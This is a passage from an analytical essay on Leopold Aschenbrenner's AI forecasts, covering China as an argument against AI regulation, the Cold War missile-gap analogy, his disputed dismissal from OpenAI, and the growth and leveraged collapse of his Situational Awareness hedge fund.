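The draft is a modest sign that China is copying American methods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which appeared the same month, argues that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The draft would move China toward such controls, but only slightly because of its exemptions. The ministry did not mention a race when it gave its reason for the rules, which could also serve to keep valuable technology at home or to give Beijing something to bargain with.

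### China as an argument against regulation

Companies and officials have often cited China when they wanted to avoid rules on AI. Sacks calls it an open secret in Washington that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including its request to train models on copyrighted work. The table gives four other cases.

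| Year | Who cited China | What they opposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate | Restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition | Congress passed none |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models | The governor vetoed it |
| 2025 | David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser | President Biden's executive order on AI | Trump revoked it |
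| 2025 | Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI rules | State laws on AI | The Senate removed the ban, 99 votes to 1 |

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safety rules in the hope of gaining a lead over its rivals. He argues that it fails even if winning is the only goal. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead of a few months gained by dropping a rule would soon disappear. Aschenbrenner could answer that a few months might be decisive during an intelligence explosion, but that is also when he thinks safety work matters most.

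The China argument against regulation does not always succeed, and when a bill fails, the argument may not be the reason. California's governor said he vetoed SB 1047 because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The companies also had commercial reasons to oppose all these rules, and would probably have found another argument without China.

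China has not obviously cut its own safety rules to keep up, either. Lovely cites Matt Sheehan, who wrote that Beijing was leading the way in AI regulation, though many Chinese rules deal more with political content than with dangerous abilities. So far, the fourth step of the argument fits the United States better than China.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him, according to Axios. Trump played down the idea, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America would stay ahead of China. Later that month, his government agreed to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing. The race framing has not prevented the laboratories from asking for restraint or the two governments from talking. But Trump used it to answer the laboratories, and it is part of the reason Amodei himself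 rejects a full pause.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear missiles. The Soviets had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and their leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. It had dozens of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union had four.

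The United States continued its build-up anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the American advantage, and brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles much faster and had more of them than the United States by about 1970. A mistaken belief had contributed to a real race, which is what critics of the AI race framing fear could happen with AI. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) urges caution about claims of an AI race, while accepting that China and Russia are real threats.

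The comparison fits poorly in several ways. The earlier mistake was about how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had, and nobody doubted that it wanted them. With AI, people disagree about whether Beijing wants to race at all. China is also much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in missiles in 1961, so if its leaders decided to race, they would start only months behind. And Aschenbrenner claimed that America's lead would not last, not that China was already ahead.

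The error about missiles was also easier to correct, because analysts could count launch pads in photographs. They have no such way to check an algorithm or a government's intentions. According to an analysis in Lawfare, AI also has no clear finish line, so it is hard to say what would count as winning or when a country could stop. Governments ordered all the missiles in the 1950s and could have ordered fewer once they knew the truth. Most of today's AI is built by private companies that want to sell it, so proof that Beijing was not racing would remove only one of their reasons to hurry.

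## The dismissal from OpenAI, the fund and the speaker's credibility

Aschenbrenner asks listeners to believe things they cannot check, such as how badly OpenAI guarded its secrets. He had worked there for less than a year, on controlling future systems rather than training the largest models. The job gave him first-hand knowledge of the company's security and a good view of its research, but no special knowledge of the Chinese or US government. He also had a grievance against OpenAI and was starting a fund that would profit if he was right about AI.

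### The dismissal as he tells it

Aschenbrenner tells Patel that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and most of them said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, which he does not describe, he sent the memo to two or so board members. The board pressed the leadership about security. Within days he learned that the leadership was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He says someone in human resources told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist. He admits that he was probably not at his most diplomatic.

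In the spring of 2024, a lawyer called Aschenbrenner in for a talk that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked about his views on AGI, how much security it needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked about his loyalty to OpenAI and what he had done in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff had signed a letter telling the board to resign, but Aschenbrenner had not. He thought the board should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. OpenAI then searched his files and dismissed him.

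The official reason for Aschenbrenner's dismissal was a leak. He had written a planning document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, and had shared it with three outside researchers for comments, which he says colleagues did all the time. He had removed a reference to a future cluster, and a link to internal slides did not work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not consider this a secret, because OpenAI had publicly given its superalignment team a four-year goal in July 2023.

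The company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who had received the document, which was by then more than six months old. Another objection was that he had told outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. According to Aschenbrenner, the company said it was dismissing him instead of giving him another warning because he had already been warned over the memo.

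Patel briefly tries to defend OpenAI by suggesting that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. He then says it is odd to treat the board as an adversary, since its job is to make sure the company follows its mission. Nobody from OpenAI was there to give the company's side.

### OpenAI's version and the 2023 breach

The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. OpenAI gave its fullest public answer to the interview in a New York Times article by Cade Metz on 4 July. A spokeswoman said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

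Metz's article revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the person was acting alone, without ties to a foreign government.

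This breach is probably not the incident in Aschenbrenner's story. OpenAI says it dealt with the breach before he joined, whereas he describes something that happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo as an employee. The transcript once linked this part of his story to an item about an incident, but Patel has since noted in a footnote that it was the wrong incident. Patel does not identify the right one, so outsiders still cannot check the event that led Aschenbrenner to write to the board.

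| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak | Agreed |
| He had raised concerns about security | Agreed |
| A hacker read internal discussions early in 2023 | Agreed |
| The security memo contributed to the dismissal | He says so and OpenAI denies it |
| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate | Disputed |
| The planning document contained nothing confidential | Disputed |
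| A major incident happened while he worked there | Known only from Aschenbrenner |
| The lawyer's questions and the remark about racism | Known only from Aschenbrenner |

OpenAI's and Aschenbrenner's accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have dismissed him for sharing the document, but treated him more strictly because he already had a warning. It could then say that his concerns were not the cause, because the warning was about how he had raised them. The memo, the warning and the planning document would settle much of this, but neither side has published them.

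Aschenbrenner's account is somewhat more credible because it includes details that do not help him, such as his lack of tact and his faulty memory of who had received the document. He also says OpenAI would have been within its rights to part with him over their disagreements. The hack, in which a stranger got into a place where employees discussed their research, supports his general complaint but not his specific fear of China.

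### The equity, the computing promise and the open letter

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI offered him shares worth close to a million dollars if he signed an agreement when he left, and that he refused because "freedom is priceless". He was just short of his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest. Vox had reported in May 2024 that other people who left could lose even shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped the condition, and Altman apologised for it.

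Turning down that much money suggests that Aschenbrenner meant what he said, though he could still have been mistaken. He was also about to start a business that depended on his talking freely about AGI, so staying silent would have hurt that business.

His complaint about computing power is better documented. When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI used this promise to recruit people, then always found something more urgent than long-term safety research. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving its share, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

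The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had grown 3.2-fold a year, the rate in Aschenbrenner's forecast, the promised amount would have been about 6% of the total after one year and 2% after two. OpenAI could have kept its promise with a rapidly shrinking share of its computing power, which makes its failure to do so harder to excuse.

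On 4 June 2024, the day of the interview, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting dangers to boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. One signatory was the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been willing to give up his OpenAI shares rather than sign the company's agreement. Aschenbrenner was not among the named signatories. The letter shows that other insiders also felt pressure to keep quiet, but it does not confirm what happened to him.

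### The fund announced on air

In the opening minute of the interview, Patel names the fund's first backers as Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former head of the software company GitHub; and Daniel Gross, an investor. Patrick Collison backed the fund even though he disagrees with Aschenbrenner about how much adding researchers speeds up progress.

Near the end, Patel asks why someone who expects AGI within a few years would start an investment firm. Aschenbrenner answers that money will still matter during the wild decade he expects after an intelligence explosion, and that investors could perhaps make 100 times their money if markets priced in AGI tomorrow. He also wants independence, because he says most people who see AGI coming work in laboratories or other positions where they cannot discuss it openly. He wants his firm to be a "brain trust" that can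 speak in public and advise important people.

He expects to profit from a sequence of bets. In 2024 Nvidia was almost the only good one, because AI already made up much of its business. AI was only a couple of per cent of business at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. If AI sales double three times, a company that gets 2% of its revenue from AI grows by 14%, while one that gets 80% from AI becomes 6.6 times as large. As AI spending spreads, the same reasoning applies to memory makers, power companies and eventually Google.

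Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise sharply later, because companies would borrow heavily to build clusters and robot factories, and people who expected to be much richer would save less. He thinks there is a serious chance of inflation-adjusted rates above 10% before 2030. Bonds would then lose value, and shares might fall too. An investor would also have to be right about when the government nationalises the laboratories.

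Patel asks how Aschenbrenner would avoid the fate of people who were right about the internet but bought and sold at the wrong times. Patel also mentions a hedge fund run by the investor Peter Thiel that had terrible returns and that a book described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner says "It blew up", calls this the case against being too theoretical, and says he will try to build the same kind of institution. "Obviously, not blowing up is task number one and two," he adds. He says his firm must be able to survive a few wrong calls, such as a year in which AI stagnates.

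### Growth and collapse

The fund, also called Situational Awareness, had more than $1.5 billion under management by October 2025, according to Fortune. Its investments went well beyond chips. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, describes investments in electricity and in Bitcoin miners, whose large power connections AI data centres can use. The Free Press lists the memory maker Micron and data-centre companies such as CoreWeave among the fund's holdings. The fund also bet that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit would fall, by selling them short. Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace much of what these companies sell.

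Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, gives the fund's returns as 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% for the first half of 2026. These returns would have turned $1 into almost $19 in 15 months. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, citing CNBC, puts the fund's peak at $45 billion, with a staff of eight.

Investment returns explain only part of that size. At the rates Varun gives, $1.5 billion in October 2025 would have become about $13 billion by the end of June. If the $45 billion is right, the rest must have come from new investors, borrowing or both.

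*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund borrowed heavily, with leverage of three to four times. At three times leverage, a fund with $10 billion of its own holds $30 billion of shares, so a 10% fall in the shares costs it $3 billion, or 30% of its own money. Its banks then make margin calls, which are demands for more cash as security. If the fund cannot pay, it has to sell shares, usually at a bad time. A fall of about 22% would lose the fund 67% of its own money at three times leverage, and a fall of about 17% would do the same at four times.

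AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and the fund faced margin calls. On Wednesday 29 July it began urgent talks with several large firms. Within 24 hours Citadel, the hedge fund founded by Ken Griffin, agreed to buy most of the fund's public shares, worth about $16 billion. A rival fund, Millennium, also bid, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that cites the Financial Times. Aschenbrenner's fund kept some public shares and most of its private investments, including about $5 billion in Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the market recovered soon after the sale.

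NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion. That is a 78% fall, but the loss reported for July was about 67%. A fund that lost 67% and ended with $10 billion would have started with about $30 billion, so the figures probably come from different dates or differ in how they count borrowed and withdrawn money. CTech, citing Reuters, applies the 67% only to the public portfolio, but it also fits the whole fund, since a 439% gain followed by a 67% loss leaves an investor up 78% on the year, close to NDTV's figure of 80%.

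Aschenbrenner had told Patel that the firm should survive if AI stagnated for a year. It nearly failed in a month, though AI had not stagnated and AI revenue was growing about as fast as he had forecast.

The Free Press says the fund went "full Kelly", Wall Street slang for seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The phrase comes from the Kelly formula, which gives the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For shares, the best leverage is roughly the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the variance of the return. If a portfolio's yearly return typically varies by 40 percentage points, the variance is 0.16. Leverage of three to four is then right only if the investor expects to beat the cost of borrowing by 48% to 64% a year. An investor who overestimates that return will bet too much, so many professionals borrow far less than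 the formula allows.

### The November letter

The fund returned to the market quickly and had made a $400 million bet by 6 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which a stock analyst later posted online. According to the letter, the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

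Investors' returns depended on when they joined. By Varun's figures, a dollar invested at the start of April 2025 was worth about $6.50 at the end of September 2026, while a dollar invested at the end of June 2026 was worth 35 cents and would need to gain 186% to recover.

The fund has stopped borrowing and selling short, is not accepting new money for now, and is hiring a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner's new rule is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He expects to sell short again one day and might borrow again, though less. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* had reported earlier in the month that he was exploring a return to leveraged trading.

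The loss has not made his forecasts more cautious. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and he now expects it in 2028. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, a Tencent article by 晓静 (2026), reports that he expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027 alone. He also predicts that the leading laboratories will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and that more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies may have little value left. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach $1 trillion, their combined revenue would have to double about every five months from August 2026.

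Aschenbrenner had warned Patel that people who state a position publicly can cling to it despite the evidence. The new dates are not a clear case of this, because other forecasters shortened their timelines in the same month and he cites METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as an example of how differently Silicon Valley and Wall Street see AI.

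### What he stands to gain

Aschenbrenner's financial interest was public from the start. Anyone who believed the forecast in the interview had a reason to buy the shares he meant to buy, or to invest in his fund. The publicity also helped him advise powerful people, which was one of his stated aims. Chana Messinger wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time that the hedge fund idea made her nervous, although she expected the essays' influence on governments to matter more.

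However, he was already arguing for these beliefs at OpenAI, before he started the fund. The companies he invests in would benefit if governments built more clusters and power stations, but some of his other advice could cost him money. Strict secrecy would slow the laboratories, and a pause for safety would delay their revenue.

His ties to Anthropic have since become much closer. In the summer of 2026 he married Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff and, according to Varun, his only direct report. Anthropic is also the fund's largest private investment. After the July sale, a stake of about $5 billion would have been half of the fund's assets of about $10 billion. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund may reduce its stake now that Anthropic is publicly traded.

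These ties are a good reason for caution about anything he now writes on Anthropic, its rivals or rules that would affect them. They matter less for the 2024 interview, which he gave before the fund made these investments. His dispute with OpenAI is the more relevant source of bias there, but other people and documents later supported his most damaging claim about the company, the bidding-war story. Patel is not a detached witness either, as Varun says the two men now share office space.

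Investing in a forecast is still better evidence of belief than talking about it. Aschenbrenner gave up other work, risked his reputation and borrowed heavily to act on what he had said. But much of the money belonged to other people. A hedge-fund manager typically keeps about a fifth of the profits but does not have to cover the same share of the losses, so even a manager with some doubts has a reason to take large risks.

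### What the returns can test

The fund's gains are evidence for one part of Aschenbrenner's argument, his prediction that AI companies would spend more than most investors expected. They did, and shares in chipmakers, data centres and power companies rose as a result. Share prices already reflect investors' expectations, so beating the market is harder than making a vague prediction that comes true. But the fund is only about two years old, most of its bets depended on the same boom, and leverage enlarged both its gains and its losses.

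The same shares would have risen if AGI were 20 years away, as long as companies kept spending. They would also have risen if China had no interest in superintelligence, since American companies were already competing with one another for customers. A profit on Micron is not evidence that Chinese spies have OpenAI's methods, that a short lead would win a war or that a government would run AGI better than a company. The July loss came from too much borrowing, so it is not evidence against those claims either.

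A different portfolio could have tested some of these claims. An investor who was confident that the government would soon take over the laboratories would be wary of owning a stake in one, unless they expected a good price or a contract that left the shareholders in place. Aschenbrenner kept his stake in Anthropic. An investor who expected a war over Taiwan late in the decade would avoid companies that depend on East Asian factories, or buy protection against such a war. According to 晓静, the fund's investments include two memory makers, SK Hynix of South Korea and Kioxia of Japan, whose business could suffer badly in a war over Taiwan.
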